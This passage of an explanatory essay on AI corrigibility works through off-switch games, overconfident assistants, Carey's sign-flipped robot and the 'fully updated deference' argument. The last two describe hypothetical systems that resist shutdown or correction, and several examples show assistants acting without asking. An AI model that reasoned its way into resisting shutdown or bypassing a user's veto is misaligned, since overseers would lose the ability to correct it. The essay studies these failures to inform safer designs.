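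Here the gain is 5, the smaller of 9 and 5. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the assistant gives some probability to both good and bad results. A power cut would stop good and bad changes alike, so the assistant would have no reason to welcome one.

Real users make mistakes. If this user gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 9(1 − e) − 5e = 9 − 14e, which is better than acting alone if e is below 36%. The paper's example of someone who shouldn't have a veto is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the person's rationality is limited, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

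Making the assistant as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve this, because it would then have no basis for choosing which flight to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Exaggerating the uncertainty made the robot more likely to defer but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of options.

### When the assistant is wrongly sure

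Suppose the assistant has changed 1,000 flights for the user and only one change caused harm, so it puts the chance of harm at 0.1%. She then starts a job with many morning meetings, and the real chance rises to 10%. The assistant still estimates that acting alone is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 50 = 9.94 and that asking is worth 9.99, before counting the interruption. Her veto adds only 0.05, so if interrupting her takes away 0.1, the assistant changes the flight without asking. In reality, acting alone is worth 4 and asking is worth 8.9 after counting the interruption, so she loses 4.9 on average each time.

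With these numbers, the assistant asks only if it puts the chance of harm above 0.1/50 = 0.2%. Even with no penalty for asking, it would act without asking if it expected her to answer wrongly more than 0.5% of the time. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the original results hold only if there is no penalty for getting the person's feedback.

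If the assistant keeps learning during use and estimates the risk from the share of past changes that went wrong, it will start asking after two more harmful changes. A reward function fixed before deployment would never adapt. Learning helps only if the assistant finds out about the harm and the user can withstand it.

A robot can become impossible to correct even when it is far from certain what a person wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last. If she wants A, she has to build at the side, but if she wants B, she can build in either place. A robot using ordinary IRL therefore doubles the odds of A when she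 builds at the side. If it started with a 20% probability for A, it reaches only 33%, so it puts its block on top and finishes B. If she builds on top, it also finishes B. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, she can't get A wherever she places her block.

They propose that the robot treat her move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear by building on top, so a block at the side must mean A. A robot that reasons this way can be corrected whatever it believed at the start. The guarantee holds only in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. It also assumes that people use the signals, so someone who wanted B but placed her block at the side without thinking would get A.

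### An error that evidence can't correct

The flight assistant could recover because its model allowed that changes might be risky. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a robot whose model has an error that no evidence can correct. A risky action is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, and only the person knows which case applies. A safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, which makes the robot count the −50 as +54.

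The faulty robot expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, so it prefers that action to the safe one whatever the person tells it. In 5% of cases, the risky action loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since the person can never gain more than 2, she would be better off without the robot. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the robot expects 0 from shutting down and at least 2 from carrying on. Her order to shut down may convince it that they are in the bad case, but it expects to gain 54 in that case instead of losing 50.

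The off-switch theorem doesn't cover this robot because the theorem assumes the robot draws correct conclusions about the person's utility. Carey thinks that designers are unlikely to get every part of a robot's model right, and that a shutdown button is most needed when part of the model is wrong.

One alternative is to build the robot to obey every shutdown order, whatever it calculates. The person can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the place where the button works, the faulty version will avoid it. Rewarding the robot heavily for shutting down makes a working robot shut down too. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have expected works if avoiding the button slightly reduces its expected reward, but fails if avoiding the button slightly increases it. Carey would still rather depend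 on one small, verified component than on an entire model having no errors.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also separates safety from the main calculation. It proves that no single reward function can satisfy five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment of a broad class. It therefore uses several reward functions in a strict order, and the safety ones rule out certain actions before the task reward is considered. If such a rule required the flight assistant to ask before changing a booking, it would ask however low it estimated the risk to be. Designers would have to decide in advance which actions need such a rule, and users would have to answer more questions.

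### Fully updated deference

The essay *updated deference* argues that even a robot without bugs may have only a temporary reason to defer. Suppose people reach for the off switch while a powerful AI system is pursuing what it believes is their goal. The system concludes that it was wrong and that one of two other goals, both equally likely, is right. Achieving the right goal would be worth 100 and achieving the wrong one 0, so picking one now has an expected value of 50. Suppose people would achieve 60 without the system, because they know the goal but are less capable. Shutting down is then better than guessing. But if the system can stay on, watch people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue it, it can expect nearly 100, so it has a reason to resist being switched off.

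Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their model. In their game, the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

Resisting is harmful mainly when the system has learned the wrong goal. This can happen because its conclusions depend on an assumed link between what people do and what they want. Once more evidence isn't worth collecting, the system averages over its remaining uncertainty and behaves like one with a fixed utility function. If the assumed link is wrong, that function may be wrong too, and people's objections won't change it because the system has already taken them into account. A system that can predict this may start resisting long before it has finished learning.

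Stuart Russell, who helped develop assistance games, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the argument in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that a system could become certain of a terrible utility function only if its designers had initially assigned the true one zero probability. With a broad prior, it would remain unsure, act cautiously and ask permission. Even if the prior left out the true function, people would probably still do far better than on their own if it included one so close that maximising it gave them 99.9% of the possible value. Russell also pointed out that staying on to watch is an action that people might want to veto, and that the system should let them do so unless watching is certain to be harmless.

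Yudkowsky answered that the system would stop accepting being switched off once it ran out of evidence worth collecting, even if it was still uncertain. He expects any learning rule that people can write today to end up far from human values. If someone did find a rule that led to the right values, the system would be safe to leave on, but it still wouldn't accept being switched off.

Much therefore depends on whether a system can end up with a wrong model it can't correct, and the earlier cases suggest that it can. A system can't separate Alice's wishes from her biases using her behaviour alone, and inverse reward design can settle on a wrong answer if its prior excludes the right one. These cases don't show that the errors would be as extreme as Yudkowsky expects. If a user can uninstall an assistant, the main effect of its false confidence is that it doesn't ask when it should.

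### Can the person judge?

The value of a veto depends on the user's judgement. If she approves every flight change without looking, asking her is worth 4, the same as acting without asking. If she catches half of the harmful changes, asking is worth 6.5.

Garber and colleagues study cases in which the user and the assistant each have information the other lacks. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she can see whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant can see which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

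| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, without saying which code it has, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an overall average of 1. They do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So an assistant that shares the user's goals can do best by sometimes acting without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational. If it could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself, which would raise the average to 2.

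However, Garber and colleagues prove that two partial remedies, giving the person more information and allowing limited communication, can each make the best assistant defer less. Full communication avoids this problem, but it may be impossible when the machine's information comes from thousands of sensor readings.

A warning is also useless if the person doesn't recognise it as one. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf will collapse, but its operator knows only that 30% of such shelves are hazardous. Taking the item is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve. The robot predicts that she would approve, and asking lowers the payoff by 100, so it goes ahead without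 asking and the shelf collapses. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, it would ask and she would stop it. Here, that understanding raises the average payoff by 96 compared with always going ahead.

Tong's robot knows about the danger, but the assistant may not know about it after a distributional shift, so its question has to include whatever the user needs to spot the danger herself. If the lunch assistant asks only whether to order a £5 meal that arrives in five minutes, the allergic user may say yes, but she will say no if it also lists the ingredients.

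Even when an assistant fully describes an outcome and asks the user about it, her answer may not be a reliable guide to what is good for her. She may approve of the outcome only because a recommender has already changed her tastes, or she may have no settled view because the outcome is unlike anything she has known.

### Deciding when to ask

The flight assistant went wrong because it used its own estimate of the risk to decide whether to ask. It could instead check whether a situation looks unlike those it learned from, and ask whenever it does. Suppose such a check flags 90% of harmful flight changes and 5% of harmless ones. With a real risk of 10%, the average results are:

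| | Asking costs 0.1 | Asking costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Always ask | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Ask when the check flags a change | 8.5 | 8.0 |

The check is most useful when each question takes a lot of the user's time, because otherwise the assistant might as well ask every time. The check also works when the assistant is overconfident about the risk, since it doesn't use the assistant's risk estimate. But it can only detect changes in the information it receives. The user's new job doesn't make an early flight look unusual, so the check would need access to her calendar to detect the change.

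An assistant can ask fewer questions if it chooses them well. Villin and colleagues' system, for example, needed fewer demonstrations when it could choose which mazes to see a person solve. But that system was given the features that might matter in advance, and an assistant facing something new may not have that information.

An assistant can also learn from several kinds of feedback at once. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops, each with its own choice model. In the model for stops, the person becomes more likely to intervene as the robot's mistakes add up. The method uses Bayes' rule to look for reward functions that explain all the feedback together, so a stop counts as evidence about what the person wants, as it does in the off-switch game.

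They tested this on small grids and simple control tasks. On their scale, 0 is a random policy and 100 is roughly the best policy under the true reward. On one grid, a policy trained on demonstrations alone scored 95, and adding stops raised the score to 100. After the system had learned the reward, they also changed how the environments worked, for example by making movements more random. On the grids, policies trained on the combined feedback generally lost less than those trained on a single kind.

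Baur and colleagues then made the simulated people behave differently from the choice models. This table shows how much of its normal score the combined system kept on two of the grids:

| Feedback that didn't fit its choice model | Share of normal score kept |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, ratings or stops | At least 90% |
| Demonstrations | 38–50% |
| All four kinds | 43–50% |

Systems that relied on one faulty kind of feedback kept as little as 10%. Combining kinds of feedback therefore protected well against most errors in a single choice model, but much less well against errors in how the system interpreted demonstrations. However, when the total amount of feedback was fixed, a single informative kind often beat a mixture on the grids.

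All the feedback was simulated, so it contained only errors the researchers had thought of. The system also measures how uncertain it is about each reward but doesn't yet use this to decide what to ask. Several kinds of feedback from the same person can also miss the same situations. For example, the allergic user's orders, ratings and complaints would all concern meals without nuts.

### Asking less of the inference

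Designers can also reduce how much depends on the learned utility. *What is ambitious value learning?*, by Rohin Shah, describes the most demanding version of the task, learning a utility function that captures what people care about so well that a system maximising it could make the world better than people could make it themselves. To ask whether this is possible even in principle, Shah assumes unlimited computing power and data. The data could include how a person would behave in any simulated situation, with false memories of how she got there. These assumptions let Shah set distributional shift aside.

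A commenter objected that the person would shift too, because someone with different experiences becomes a different person with different values. Shah suggested starting from the person as she is now and treating her existing memories as part of her. But Shah accepted that if new experiences still changed her values, the search for her one true utility function would be doomed. Shah considers ambitious value learning difficult and probably the wrong aim.

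Narrow value learning aims only to learn what a person wants within a limited task. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues trace the idea to Paul Christiano and think a single reward function can work well for such tasks. People buying groceries or planning a trip usually know how they would trade price against quality or time against comfort. But they may have no fixed rate for trading a career against a friendship.

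A narrow assistant can't help with decisions that involve several tasks. If it has inferred only how much a user minds waiting a minute for lunch, it can't advise her on whether to take a job with shorter lunch breaks. Distributional shift can also still occur within a narrow task, since the meal with nuts was an ordinary lunch order. But keeping the task narrow limits what a wrong utility function can affect. Designers could combine many narrow systems and switch between them, but a system that gains from switching might then steer the user towards whichever task is easiest to score well on.

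For assistants with a wider scope, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose following norms suited to the assistant's role instead of maximising the user's preferences. Under these norms, a good assistant doesn't assume that what a user wanted in one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help the user hurt someone else. It still has to learn what the user likes, but it doesn't act on those preferences alone.

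They argue that developers already do much of this without describing it that way. People who compare a chat assistant's answers often judge whether the answers are helpful, truthful and harmless, rather than which ones they would personally enjoy.

A norm can supply what a user's choices leave out. If asking about allergies is part of the role of ordering food, the lunch assistant will ask on the first day, even though nothing in the user's orders suggests a problem. This is similar to including the possibility of an allergy in the prior, except that the designer can draw on what waiters and cooks have learned.

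In exchange, the designer gives up having one quantity to maximise. Regret no longer fully measures how well the assistant is doing, and guarantees based on it are no longer enough to show that the assistant's behaviour is acceptable. The user may also get less of what she wants when a norm conflicts with her wishes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that everyone with a stake in the norms should negotiate and agree on them, which could be slow and contentious.

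Developers also have to build the norms into the assistant. If they train it with a reward model fitted to people's judgements, the assistant can learn to exploit the model's errors, just as it can exploit errors about users' tastes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that explicit methods for reasoning about norms could help in situations far from past experience, but researchers have mostly yet to combine such methods with machine learning. Written norms can also fail when circumstances change. An assistant that follows a norm of asking about allergies could still order grapefruit for a user who has just started taking a medicine that reacts with it.
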